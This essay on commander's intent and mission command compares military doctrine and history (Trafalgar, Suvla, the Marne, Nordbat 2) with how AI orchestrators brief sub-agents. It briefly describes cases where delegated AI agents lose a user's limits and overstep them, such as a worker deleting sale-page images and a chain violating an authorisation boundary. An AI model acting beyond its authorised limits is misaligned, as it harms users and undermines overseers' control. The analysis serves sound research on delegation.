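# Commander's intent and mission command as precedents for preserving purpose through delegation

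## The problem of keeping a purpose intact when work is delegated

Commander's intent and mission command are linked military practices for delegating work under uncertainty. An officer who gives an order also explains the reason for it, so that the people carrying it out can change their method when the plan no longer fits and still achieve what the officer wanted. Designers of AI systems now face a similar problem, because some of these systems split a user's request into parts and hand the parts to other AI systems, which act on whatever message reaches them.

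A purpose can get lost as orders are restated at each echelon (level of command, such as company, battalion or brigade). An order rarely passes down word for word, because each unit needs more specific instructions than the one above it. Suppose a brigade commander tells a battalion to hold the high ground beside a river until nightfall so that a supply column can cross the bridge, and not to damage the bridge. The battalion commander tells one company to occupy the nearest hill until nightfall, and the company commander tells a platoon to dig in on the hill's southern slope. Each order is a reasonable version of the one above it, and the platoon has a task it can carry out, but it doesn't know that a column is coming. If the column takes another crossing, the platoon will keep holding a slope that no longer matters. If enemy vehicles appear on the bridge, the soldiers may blow it up because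 nobody told them not to.

A commander who restates an order for subordinates can pass on the task but omit its purpose, the reason for doing it. They can also omit a limit, which is something a higher commander has forbidden or reserved for their own approval. Even careful commanders can do this, because a platoon leader has little use for the brigade's whole plan and every commander in between must choose what to leave out. The purpose is easy to omit because the task makes sense without it.

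### Commander's intent and mission command

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and its end state, meaning the conditions that should hold when the operation is over. In a river crossing, for example, the intent could be that the column must be across by nightfall with the bridge still usable. Marine Corps University's *The Cmdr's Intent*, a short training lesson, describes the intent as the most lasting part of a mission and the guide to follow when a subordinate has no specific order. It adds that the detail needed in the statement depends on how long the commander and subordinates have worked together and how much experience they have.

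In mission command, a commander states the result wanted and the reason for it, and leaves much of the method to the subordinate. Detailed command, its opposite, prescribes the steps and keeps decisions at the top. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command, argues for mission command on the grounds that war is chaotic, no plan covers every case, no single person knows enough to make every important decision, and the people on the spot often see more than their superiors do. The Army accepts tighter control for operations in which several units must act in close concert, such as an air assault. A senior officer quoted in Joint Staff J7's *Mission Command* (2020), a paper from the training directorate of the U.S. Joint Staff, calls it a myth that mission command means weak control, and describes a shared understanding of intent as a powerful method of control in its own right.

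### Agents, orchestrators and briefs

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can continue a text it is given. A language-model agent is such a model combined with software that turns some of its writing into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email, and feeds the results back to it as text. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), these agents handle more variety than software that follows a set plan, but are often less reliable.

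The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, including the agent's instructions, the conversation so far, the files the agent has opened and the results of its actions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, an open-source framework for personal agents, treat the window as a finite working memory that fills quickly. Reasoning gets worse even before the window is full, because stale material crowds out what still matters. Agent software often responds by replacing the older conversation with a summary, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a summary can drop a limit the user stated at the start. This can happen before the agent has delegated anything, and the agent carries on with no sign that the limit is missing.

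Delegation also reduces how much an agent must hold in its context window. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a request into subtasks and assigns them to other agents. A sub-agent works on a subtask assigned by another agent and may pass parts of it to its own sub-agents. The brief is the message in which an orchestrator gives a sub-agent its work. A handoff is any point where one agent's message becomes the basis for another agent's actions. The original request is the user's own words, before any agent has restated them.

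Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows the usual arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a sub-agent starts with a fresh context window and does not see the user's conversation or the files the main agent has read. It works from the main agent's written summary of the task. The sub-agent may read dozens of files, but it returns only a final report, so the main agent's window gains a short summary instead of all the files. In its developer guide, Anthropic adds that sub-agents can work in parallel, carry specialised instructions and have a restricted set of tools.

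Other designers have made the same choice. In *Hermes* (2026), a system for long chains of reasoning, a sub-agent sees only its assigned piece and not the original problem, which leaves the delegating agent room for many rounds of work. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that write mathematics in a form a computer can check. The orchestrator picks each sub-agent's role, instructions, background notes, files and model, and the sub-agent cannot see the orchestrator's conversation. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, includes a set of orchestration rules that require every sub-agent prompt to be self-contained.

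An ordinary sub-agent has some knowledge beyond its brief, but it lacks the conversation in which the user explained what they wanted and did not want. Its model brings general knowledge from training, and with the right tools it can look things up. In Claude Code, most sub-agents also load the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. Two built-in types skip both, and Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that must reach a sub-agent without those files. A variant called a fork inherits the whole conversation.

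*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) describes the arrangement formally. An agent receives a task *x* and passes on an instruction *d*, which may be identical to *x* or may differ because the agent has divided the task, left out sensitive context or rephrased the intent. The sub-agent responds to *d* alone and sees neither *x* nor the reasoning that produced *d*. If the sub-agent delegates in turn, it writes its own instruction, *d′*, without having seen *x*, so *d′* can include what *d* omitted only if the sub-agent finds it elsewhere or guesses it. Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation by default.

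Zhu and colleagues point out that a brief is ordinary prose, with no fixed form that would reveal an omission, so a correct handoff depends on how well the orchestrator writes. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends that a brief include the exact question, the sources the sub-agent may use, the permitted tools and actions, the format of the answer, the criteria of success, and the point at which to stop and report uncertainty. This list has a place for limits but not for the reason behind the question, although the criteria of success come close to an end state.

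*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark in which agents hold different roles in a company, lists requests with too little information among three recurring kinds of delegation failure. In those cases, the receiving agent lacked something it needed to act. A missing purpose is harder to notice because the sub-agent can finish its task without it.

Meaning can also change when the wording stays the same. Reid and colleagues give an invented case in which an agent managing an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes another blackout. Joint Staff J7 likewise notes that what a commander writes and what subordinates read may differ greatly, and suggests testing a statement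 of intent on a few readers before issuing it.

### The website example

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an orchestrator to have the website ready for Friday's sale and adds that no customer may be emailed without the owner's approval. The orchestrator asks a sub-agent, the page-speed agent, to speed up the pages. The page-speed agent decides that old images are slowing the site and tells another sub-agent, the worker, to delete images older than 90 days, some of which belong to the sale page.

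If each brief contains only the instruction just given, and no standing project file repeats the owner's words, the parties have the following information.

| Party | Information it has | Information it lacks |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Owner (the user) | The purpose, the date and the limit on email | What the agents have passed to one another |
| Orchestrator | The original request, including the limit | That the page-speed agent has ordered a deletion |
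| Page-speed agent | The instruction to speed up the pages | The sale, the date and the limit on email |
| Worker | The instruction to delete images older than 90 days | The wish for faster pages, the sale, the date and the limit on email |

The connection between the old images and the sale page is in the website's files, but nobody in the chain has mentioned it in a message.

### Two tests of faithfulness

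A delegation chain is faithful when its final actions serve the user's purpose and stay within the user's limits. A chain can do one without the other. An agent that emailed every customer on Thursday to announce the sale would serve the owner's purpose but break the owner's limit. An agent that did nothing would respect the limit but leave the website unready.

Recent work on AI delegation also distinguishes goals from boundaries. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, separates the purposes of a delegation, including which comes first when they conflict, from its authorisation boundaries, which determine what actions, data and dealings with other parties are out of bounds. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether chains of agents keep to what the user authorised, states that the goal and the boundary "are not the same object" and illustrates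 this with a chain in which the goal survives every handoff while the boundary weakens, drops out and is finally violated. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes clarity of intent and clear boundaries in its definition of delegation, along with the transfer of authority and responsibility.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) divides the problem more finely, listing four ways an agent can depart from its mandate: in the goal it pursues, the authority it exercises, the constraints it respects, and the way it carries out a task over time. Here, authority and constraints both count as limits. The way a sub-agent works matters when it defeats the purpose or crosses a limit. Otherwise the sub-agent decides how to work, much as a subordinate would under mission command.

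Both tests compare the chain's final actions with the original request. The chain may therefore be unfaithful even if a worker does exactly what its brief asks, because the brief itself may be wrong. An outsider can check the limit on emailing customers more easily than the purpose. A log will usually show whether an agent emailed a customer, although it may be unclear whether an automatic receipt counts. Purpose takes more judgement. The owner never said that the sale page should keep its pictures, so an observer has to infer this from what a website ready for a sale would look like.

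The question is whether passing the user's purpose down the chain, as armies pass down a commander's intent, keeps AI delegation faithful on both tests. The military evidence consists of doctrine, historical cases, and tests and surveys of officers. Doctrine records what armies want their officers to do and why, but it doesn't prove that the practice works. Historical cases have real stakes, but writers choose them knowing how the battle ended. Tests of officers measure how well intent passes between people who share years of training.

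For AI agents, a formal argument can establish when knowing the purpose would change a sub-agent's choice. Controlled experiments address the question most directly, because researchers can give the goal to one group of agents, withhold it from another and compare the results. However, the researchers design the tasks themselves. Reports from deployed systems cover real users and real losses, but they seldom allow a comparison with what the same agents would have done with a better brief.

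## What military doctrine says about stating intent

Doctrine is the set of principles that an armed force teaches its members and expects them to apply with judgement. Its rules on stating intent go back to nineteenth-century Prussia, whose armies fought over areas too large for one commander to direct every unit in detail.

### From Moltke's directives to the current manuals

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan held with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. According to *ADP 6-0*, he wanted commanders to issue only essential orders that named the main objective and each unit's mission and left the tactics to subordinates. He thought a commander who kept intervening took over others' work and ended up with more than he could do. The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) traces today's practice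 to his *Weisungen* (roughly, instructions or directives), which stated an overall intent without tying subordinates to a single approach.

Moltke also expected officers to restate orders as they passed them down. In a passage quoted in a Small Wars Journal article, he advised that the higher the authority, the shorter and more general its orders should be, with each lower command adding whatever precision it needed.

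The Germans wrote *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", into their regulations in 1888. It obliged officers and non-commissioned officers to do whatever they personally judged the situation required, even when this went against earlier directives. *ADRP 6-0* (2012), a longer companion to the U.S. Army's manual on command, describes the central idea of *Auftragstaktik* as understanding and achieving the broader purpose of a task.

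American regulations contained much of the idea of mission command before the Army had a name for it. The Field Service Regulations of 1905 told officers to stress the object of an order and leave the means open, especially if the situation might change before the order arrived. The Army dates its preference for mission command to the 1980s. Its main operations manual, FM 100-5, made initiative one of four basic tenets in 1982. The term "mission command" came later, first appearing in Army doctrine in the early 2000s, according to a news article from Joint Base Langley-Eustis, a military base in Virginia.

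The 2012 edition of *ADP 6-0* used "mission command" for both a philosophy of command and a set of staff tasks and systems, and Army leaders came to disagree about what it required. The 2019 edition narrowed the term to the Army's approach to command and control, the general name for directing forces. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (2019) says that soldiers and senior leaders had asked for this distinction. An Army War College article, *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, treats the definition in *ADP 6-0* as current doctrine.

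### The parts of the definition

The Army takes its definition of commander's intent from joint doctrine, which all the U.S. services share. The intent clearly and concisely expresses "the purpose of the operation and the desired military end state". It should allow subordinates to achieve the results the commander wants "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned".

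The Army wants the commander's intent to explain a purpose broader than the one in the unit's own mission, by relating the unit's operation to the higher commander's plan. In the river example, the battalion's mission is to hold the high ground so that the enemy cannot fire on the bridge. The broader purpose is to get supplies to the forward units that night.

Commanders can describe the end state as the condition of their own force in relation to the enemy, the ground and nearby civilians. For example, by nightfall the column should be across the bridge, the bridge should still be usable, and the battalion should control every position from which the enemy could fire on the bridge. A subordinate can check these conditions without knowing how the commander expected to achieve them.

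The Army wants the intent to be short because subordinates may have to act on it "without further orders." They need it most when they have lost contact with the commander, so soldiers two echelons down should be able to remember it without the written order. The Army considers anything longer than a brief paragraph probably too long. *Commander's Intent Defined* (Ettore, 1993), an article for Marine officers, adds that a short statement is easier to send by radio and to remember under extreme stress.

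The Army also tells commanders to write the intent themselves and, when possible, to deliver it in person so that subordinates can ask questions immediately. William Slim, a British field marshal of the Second World War, had others write his operation orders but drafted the paragraph on his intention himself.

### How an operation order carries purpose

The standard Army order has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. The intent belongs under execution, before the tasks for each subordinate unit. The table shows how the battalion commander in the river example might fill in the order for the companies.

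| Part of the order | What the battalion commander writes |
| :- | :- |
| Situation | Enemy vehicles are approaching the river. The brigade commander wants supplies to reach the forward units tonight, with the column across by nightfall and the bridge still usable. |
| Mission | The battalion holds the high ground beside the river until nightfall (task) in order to keep enemy fire off the bridge while the column crosses (purpose). |
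| Execution: intent | The column must get through so that the forward units have supplies tonight. At nightfall the column is across, the bridge is usable and the enemy holds no position from which to fire on it. |
| Execution: tasks to subordinates | A Company holds the nearest hill until nightfall in order to keep enemy guns off it. B Company blocks the road from the east in order to protect A Company's flank. |
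| Execution: coordinating instructions | No unit damages the bridge without the brigade commander's approval. All units report when the column is across. |
| Sustainment | Arrangements for ammunition, food and medical care. |
| Command and signal | The commander's location, the next in command, and radio frequencies. |

The execution paragraph would also include a concept of operations, which explains how the companies' actions fit together. The Army calls this type of order a mission order. It tells commanders to leave out anything that standing procedures already cover and to include only essential coordinating instructions.

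The purposes nest, meaning each unit's purpose helps accomplish the task of the unit above. A Company keeps enemy guns off the hill to help the battalion hold the high ground. The battalion holds it to keep fire off the bridge so that the brigade can bring its column across. The company commander in turn tells a platoon to dig in on the southern slope to block the track to the summit.

The battalion commander has to copy the brigade's ban on damaging the bridge into the order because the ban doesn't follow from A Company's task or purpose. The company commander could keep enemy guns off the hill by destroying the bridge that the enemy needed to reach it.

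### The two-levels-up rule

Under the two-levels-up rule, a subordinate should know the intent of both the immediate superior and that superior's superior. The 2019 edition of the Army's *ADP 6-0* says that each commander's intent "nests within the commander's intent two levels up" and that understanding the intent two echelons up helps units work towards the same end. The corresponding passage in the 2012 edition says only that commanders should set their own intent within that of their higher commander.

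The Marines stated the rule much earlier. Ettore wrote in 1993 that every Marine must know the intent two levels up. He also described an order format that gives subordinates both the higher commander's intent, in the situation paragraph, and the issuing commander's intent, under execution.

Downes (1993), in *The Decline of the Mission/The Rise of Intent*, explains why a subordinate needs to know the commander's intent as well as the order. An order is a superior's best judgement of how to serve the commander above, given what the superior knows at the time. If the situation changes, the order and everything else except the intent can become out of date.

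Suppose the enemy ignores the hill and places guns on a nearby ridge that also overlooks the bridge, and the platoon leader has lost radio contact with the company. A platoon leader who knows only that the company wants enemy guns kept off the hill has no reason to move, because the track is blocked and the hill is clear. The platoon's task and the company commander's purpose both assumed that the enemy would want the hill, so neither helps once the enemy uses the ridge instead. A platoon leader who also knows the battalion's intent can see that the guns on the ridge threaten the column and can fire on them.

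The rule still doesn't ensure that the top commander's intent reaches the lowest units. The platoon is three echelons below the brigade, so two levels up from its leader is only the battalion. The platoon learns that the bridge must stay usable only because the battalion commander repeated this condition. The battalion commander could have left it out and still satisfied the rule. According to Downes, if one commander issues tasks without an intent, the officers below must base their own statements on their best guess of what higher commanders want.

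Some writers on intent recommend passing down less than the rule requires. Angus Fletcher, a professor who studies storytelling, and Lieutenant Colonel Tom Gaines studied special operations teams. Their advice, published through the Modern War Institute at West Point, is to give each person one critical action and the reason for it. In their example, a commander plans to take a hill to cover a unit below. The commander tells a team leader to fire on the hill so that other teams can capture it, and the team leader tells a soldier to keep the machine guns supplied so that the gunners can keep firing.

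Each person gets a short, memorable message. However, the team leader doesn't learn about the unit below from it, and would keep firing after that unit had moved away. Fletcher and Gaines point out that a leader who knows the reason for taking the hill could abandon the attack in that case. In their example the commander knows the reason, and under the two-levels-up rule the team leader would know it too.

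### Limits, reports and back-briefs

The armed forces give subordinates a purpose and limits on what they may do, and require them to report and to confirm that they have understood.

The intent limits subordinates, who may use their initiative only to bring about the end state it describes. Commanders also keep some decisions for themselves. The Air Force expects a commander's guidance to include constraints, restraints and risks, meaning what subordinates must do, what they must not do and how much danger they may accept. Under Air Force doctrine, mission command also gives nobody the right to make decisions outside the commander's legal authority. The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) cites the law of armed conflict as a lasting restriction on every mission.

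The Army calls action within these limits disciplined initiative. It requires subordinates to follow their orders until the orders no longer suit the situation, and then to adjust. The 2012 edition allows commanders to depart from orders only when the orders are unlawful, needlessly risk soldiers' lives or no longer fit the situation.

Before departing from an order, a subordinate should consider whether the action would further the higher commander's intent, and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting coordination with other units. The main consideration is urgency. If there is time, the subordinate should report the new situation and recommend an action. In doubtful cases, the Army prefers action within the intent to waiting.

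In the river example, a company commander with a working radio should call the battalion before attacking the ridge, because another company may already be moving there. If the commander has no radio and the column is already on the bridge, the commander should attack. In either case, the company may not blow up the bridge, because the brigade commander has reserved that decision. The preference for action applies to the choice of method and does not override that limit.

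A subordinate who departs from an order must say so. The 2012 edition tells subordinates to inform their superiors as soon as possible, and Australian doctrine asks for a report at the earliest opportunity. Under the 2019 edition, subordinates should ordinarily report what they intend to do before acting, then proceed unless the commander refuses permission. The superior can then stop a mistake or move other units in support.

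In a back-brief, which happens earlier, the subordinate explains the plan to the superior, who checks whether both understand the mission the same way. The Australian Defence Force requires subordinate commanders to give back-briefs regularly. It warns that without them, a commander may direct an imaginary battle while the subordinate fights a different one.

The Army's manual includes an early example from the American Civil War, although it does not use the term for it. On 4 April 1864, Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, telling him to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman replied on 10 April with his plan and his understanding of the task, adding that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union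 general. The lines the Army quotes from Grant's letter don't mention this aim. By stating a reason for the attack, Sherman gave Grant a better chance to correct any misunderstanding than if he had merely repeated the order.

### The conditions for mission command

The 2019 edition of the Army's mission command doctrine lists seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Competence was not among the six principles in the 2012 edition. Commanders must now judge how competent their subordinates are before deciding how much freedom to give them.

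Trust and shared understanding take time to build. According to the Army, trust grows through shared experience and training, and shared understanding begins with common doctrine, schooling and professional language. Both help a short statement of intent work, because the reader can fill in much of what the writer left out. Shared understanding can fade, so the Army tells commanders to keep communicating during an operation.

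The Australians add an eighth principle, verification. A commander remains responsible for the outcome after delegating the work and must therefore check both the subordinate's planning and the execution. The Australians recommend following, checking, supporting and adapting as the work proceeds, and reject treating mission command as "set and forget".

They also describe a spectrum from mission command to prescriptive command, their name for detailed command. A less experienced team needs more detailed orders, and a team with little trust needs tighter control. The Air Force excludes nuclear operations and some other work from the decentralised approach because they require uniformity. It also allows commanders to keep decisions when subordinates lack the ability or information to make them.

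### Disagreement over method and priorities

Military writers agree that an intent should leave subordinates room to choose their method, but they disagree about whether it should describe a method. The Army allows commanders to include key tasks, which are the significant activities the whole force must perform to reach the end state, such as controlling a piece of ground. These are not assignments for particular units, and the commander should give the purpose of each one. The Australian definition goes further by making method one of the three parts of an intent, alongside purpose and end state. Method in this sense is meant to describe what the force must accomplish, not how.

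Other texts leave less room for method. The U.S. joint definition names only purpose and end state, and Joint Staff J7 recommends focusing the intent on what and why. The Marine Corps University definition that Ettore reports requires an end state and makes purpose optional. When time is short, he expects commanders to give the end state alone. But his sample end states include reasons. In one, the enemy is blocked north of a road so that another company can move freely. A commander who follows these samples will pass on a purpose even without stating it separately.

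Downes wants the intent to describe what the commander will do to the enemy and how the enemy should behave as a result, without any suggestion of how to accomplish the mission. Subordinates can then find another way to cause the same behaviour if the first plan fails. He also ranks intent above the mission, so a subordinate whose mission has become useless should abandon it and follow the intent.

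Key tasks help when subordinates have lost the plan but still need to act together. If every company knows that the force must control the high ground, each can decide which part to take. But key tasks depend on assumptions about the situation. If the column switches to another crossing, "control the high ground" becomes bad advice, while "get the column across by nightfall" still applies. The Army's requirement to give a purpose for each key task reduces this danger, because a subordinate can tell when the reason for the task no longer holds.

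The comparison below covers the Army's two editions, the Marine definition and the Air Force and Australian manuals.

| Text | Contents of the intent | Method | Link to higher commanders |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| *ADP 6-0* (2012) | Purpose, key tasks and desired outcome | Through key tasks | Within the higher commander's intent |
| *ADP 6-0* (2019) | May include purpose, key tasks and end state | Through key tasks, each with its purpose | Two levels up |
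| Ettore (Marine Corps University definition) | End state required, purpose optional | Not listed, and no tasks assigned | Two levels up |
| U.S. Air Force | Purpose, end state and what must be accomplished, with limits and risks | Excludes how | Within the higher echelon's intent |
| Australian Defence Force | Purpose, method and end state, with resources and constraints when necessary | Required, as what and not how | Related to the higher commander's intent |

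A second disagreement concerns statements with more than one priority. Fletcher and Gaines criticise orders such as "Take that hill, and don't lose any soldiers", because a subordinate who cannot do both has no guidance on which to give up. They tell commanders to rank the two, for example by ordering subordinates to take the hill with as few losses as possible, or to take it only if they can do so without losses.

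Ranking works for aims that a commander is willing to trade against each other. In the Australian manual's general ranking, the mission usually comes before personnel and personnel before resources on operations, while in training personnel come first and the mission last. Limits are different because the commander does not want subordinates to trade them away. If the battalion commander ranked keeping the bridge undamaged below getting the column across, a company might decide that damage was acceptable. Joint Staff J7 handles risk another way, advising commanders to state which risks they accept and who may accept them, and to issue this guidance with the intent.

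### The weight of doctrine as evidence

These manuals' agreement carries less weight than their number suggests, because their writers share sources and wording. The Australian passage on when to depart from a plan follows the U.S. Army's 2019 text almost sentence by sentence, including the advice for doubtful cases. Australia's endorsement shows that its forces found the American rule worth adopting, but they did not discover it independently.

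The services also admit that their practice has differed from their doctrine. The Air Force writes that its doctrine praised decentralised execution for decades while its operations became centralised at all levels. In the Joint Base Langley-Eustis article, General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, complained that the Army preached mission command but did not necessarily practise it day to day.

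None of these manuals compares units that received a good statement of intent with similar units that did not, so they are evidence only of what experienced institutions prescribe.

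## Historical cases in which purpose held or was lost

Historians can trace what a commander told subordinates in a particular operation, what they did with it, and how the operation ended, all of which the manuals leave out. The five cases here begin with an admiral who wrote to his captains directly and end with officials who had to guess what a dictator wanted.

### Nelson's memorandum at Trafalgar

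In October 1805 a British fleet under Vice-Admiral Horatio Nelson was waiting off the Spanish port of Cadiz for the French and Spanish ships to come out. Admirals gave orders in battle by flag signals, which captains could easily miss in smoke or bad weather. Nelson opened his secret memorandum of 9 October by writing that it was almost impossible to form forty ships into a line of battle in variable winds and thick weather. He therefore explained before the battle that he meant to cut off part of the enemy fleet and attack it with about a quarter more ships than it had.

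Nelson also wrote in the memorandum that a captain who could not see or understand the signals would do nothing very wrong by placing his ship alongside an enemy's. According to Antiques Trade Gazette's auction report *No Captain can do very wrong if he places his Ship alongside*, Nelson sent the memorandum to all of his captains. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Trafalgar memorandum signed by Nelson* is a catalogue entry for the copy he addressed to Captain Edward Codrington of the *Orion*. Codrington therefore had Nelson's own words rather than another officer's rewritten version.

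Nelson also sent the plan to his second-in-command, Vice-Admiral Cuthbert Collingwood. In the covering letter, which The 1805 Club reproduces, he admitted that he could only guess where the enemy would be, and said he was sending the plan to put Collingwood "perfectly at ease respecting my intentions".

Nelson's rule about signals is closer to a task than a purpose, because it gives no reason. It was a good fallback because he wanted a close fight at superior odds, and nearly any captain who closed with an enemy ship would help bring one about. A captain who had read the whole memorandum could also see the reason for the rule, and so had some chance of noticing if it stopped making sense.

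On 21 October Nelson attacked 33 enemy ships with 27. The British won without losing a ship, although Nelson died in the battle. Captain George Hope of the *Defence* later wrote on his copy of the memorandum that Nelson had attacked "agreeable to these Instructions", in a note printed in *Nelson's Letters and Dispatches*.

### The hills above Suvla Bay

In August 1915 General Sir Ian Hamilton tried to break the deadlock on the Gallipoli peninsula, where Ottoman troops had confined his forces to small areas near the coast. His main attack would go from the Anzac beachhead up to the heights of Sari Bair, while a new corps under Lieutenant General Sir Frederick Stopford landed to the north at Suvla Bay. Stopford's corps needed to move quickly because Ottoman reinforcements would soon arrive.

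The Gallipoli Association's *22 July 1915* describes a meeting with Stopford about the landing, at which Hamilton was keen to explain his plan to seize the high ground of Tekke Tepe and Kiretch Tepe by a sudden attack. The written orders had a different emphasis. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, they gave Stopford the main objective of taking Suvla Bay and holding it as a base for the forces in the north. He was to take the low hills behind the bay quickly, then the heights to the north and east. After that, it was "hoped" that his troops could help the attack on Sari Bair.

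The orders still included the hills, but now placed them after the base and reduced the connection with the main attack to a hope. Weapons and Warfare faults the orders for putting too little weight on that connection. Hamilton's purpose had therefore weakened before Stopford restated it.

The purpose weakened further at the next echelon, where Major General Frederick Hammersley commanded one of Stopford's divisions. According to the Gallipoli Association's *03 August 1915*, secrecy and vague, changing orders had so blurred the objective that Hammersley at one stage had the plan backwards. He thought one of the main reasons for the Anzac attack was to draw attention away from his own landing. A commander who believes this has little reason to hurry inland, since he doesn't think anyone at Anzac is relying on him.

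Hamilton was two levels above Hammersley, so the modern two-levels-up rule would have required Hammersley to know Hamilton's intent. A back-brief would probably have exposed the mistake when Hammersley explained how the two attacks fitted together.

The landing began on the night of 6 August. Stopford's troops took some of the nearer hills, but *The Landings at Suvla Bay, 1915* criticises him for consolidating at the bay when his orders were to strike out beyond it. It overstates the case by claiming that no Turkish opposition stood in his way. HuffPost's *Gallipoli* gives 1,600 British casualties on the first day, from snipers and from artillery on the high ground. It also says the opportunity closed around 10 August, by which time Ottoman reinforcements had matched the British in numbers. Hamilton replaced Stopford on 15 August. In his official despatch, published in The Gazette, he praised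 the troops and wrote that after their first successes "had come hesitation".

Hamilton's orders for another part of the same offensive led to the opposite mistake. He wanted the troops at Helles, in the south, to hold the enemy in place, but General Street, who directed the attack there, took the orders as permission to attempt a full breakthrough, which failed. *The Landings at Suvla Bay, 1915* attributes the mistake to a pattern of poor communication from Hamilton's headquarters.

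### Hentsch's authority at the Marne

In early September 1914 a gap opened between the German First and Second Armies as they advanced towards Paris, and French and British troops moved into it. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff and a nephew of the Prussian Moltke, was far away in Luxembourg. On 8 September he sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, the head of his intelligence section, to visit the armies at the front.

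Roads to the Great War (2024), a history blog, reprints the opening of an official memorandum on Hentsch's mission, which Erich Ludendorff signed in May 1917. According to the memorandum, Moltke verbally instructed Hentsch to drive to five armies, a round trip of some 400 miles, and report back. Hentsch had asked for an inquiry in 1914, but Moltke was dead by the time the army held one.

At Second Army headquarters, Hentsch found General Karl von Bülow convinced that his army was close to destruction and in favour of retreat. The next day Hentsch went to the First Army and described its precarious position. Both armies withdrew, and Germany lost its chance of a quick victory in the west.

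Whether Hentsch could order a retreat is still disputed. *Peebles Profiles Episode XI*, a biographical sketch, gives him "sweeping powers" to make whatever adjustments were necessary. On this reading, a general staff officer was more than a courier, because the army expected him to know his chief's wishes and allowed him to issue orders. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4* describes an ambiguous verbal directive and concludes that nobody can now tell whether it covered a retreat. In a common account between these two, Hentsch could not start a retreat but could direct one that had already begun, so that it closed the gap.

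The evidence may never settle the matter. According to Magistoria's *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), Moltke never put the instructions on paper, and neither he nor Hentsch made notes of their last conversation. The only contemporary document is Hentsch's report, written on 15 September, after the retreat.

Hentsch's instructions lacked a limit on his authority. He had heard Moltke's wishes first-hand, so the purpose had not faded through several restatements. But an army commander who met him had no text showing whether he was hearing Moltke's decision, which he had to obey, or a staff officer's advice, which he could dispute. One written sentence on whether Hentsch could order a retreat would have made his authority clear to both men.

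### Nordbat 2 and the orders it ignored

Nordbat 2 was a Swedish-led battalion, with a Danish tank company, in the United Nations peacekeeping force in Bosnia. Ingesson's doctoral thesis, *The Politics of Combat* (2016), uses it to show how the habits of small units affect political results. The Swedish army had adopted German mission tactics during the Second World War and expected its units to fight on alone if a Soviet invasion cut them off from command. Officers learned that hesitating was worse than making a mistake. Ingesson writes in *Trigger-Happy, Autonomous, and Disobedient*, an article in The Strategy Bridge, that they could disobey orders and break rules as long as the mission succeeded.

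The first commander, Colonel Ulf Henricsson, had no clear statement of purpose from his government. He wrote that even ten years later he did not know exactly what its objectives had been. By his account, former prime minister Carl Bildt told him in 2004 that Sweden had wanted to show the rest of Europe that it was not a free rider. Henricsson had gone back to the original UN mandate and concluded for himself that protecting civilians came first. He announced this publicly before the battalion left and warned that soldiers might die.

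His subordinates could act on it without further instructions. In December 1993 a Swedish platoon was guarding a hospital when a much larger Croat force mined the only road and demanded that the platoon hand over three Muslim nurses. The platoon's commander, Captain Stewe Simson, radioed the battalion, which told him the decision was his. He refused and prepared to fight, although he did not expect his men to survive a full assault. The Croats fired mortars, then offered to leave the nurses alone in return for free passage into the compound, and Simson refused again. In the morning the Croats negotiated and dropped their demands.

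The same habits led the battalion to break limits set by its superiors. UN rules allowed soldiers to fire in self-defence only after they had ordered the attacker to stop and fired a warning shot, but Nordbat 2 often shot back without doing either. In April 1994, under Henricsson's successor, Danish tanks on their way to help an observation post came under attack and fired 72 shells in reply. The Bosnian Serbs admitted nine dead, while other estimates ran to 150. The UN regional command threatened to send the battalion commander home. When the Swedish government tried to restrain Henricsson, he told his radio operator to pretend that the link was down until he could tell Stockholm what he had already done.

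Ingesson judges that the battalion protected civilians where more obedient units stood by, but also that it escaped its elected government's control. By the two tests of faithfulness, it served the purpose but broke the limits. Whether it served the purpose, however, depends on whose purpose counts. Henricsson had chosen to make protecting civilians the purpose himself, although Ingesson argues from Swedish press coverage and the situation in Bosnia that this was the government's main objective too.

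Henricsson's conduct also went beyond mission command as the manuals now describe it. Under them, a subordinate who departs from an order should report it, but Henricsson cut the link to his superiors so that they could not intervene.

### Officials who worked towards Hitler

Officials in Nazi Germany had to infer what their leader wanted. According to *Working Towards the Führer* (Kershaw, 1993), Hitler seldom wrote policy documents, disliked reading them, and had stopped meeting his ministers as a cabinet by early 1938. His occasional directives on civilian matters were usually oral and cryptic, and reached ministries through an intermediary.

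Kershaw took his title from a speech given in February 1934 by Werner Willikens, an agriculture official. Willikens told his audience that Hitler could hardly order from above everything he meant to achieve, so "it is the duty of everybody to try to work towards the Führer". He complained that too many people waited for instructions, and promised that those who correctly anticipated Hitler's wishes would one day be rewarded when their work suddenly received legal confirmation.

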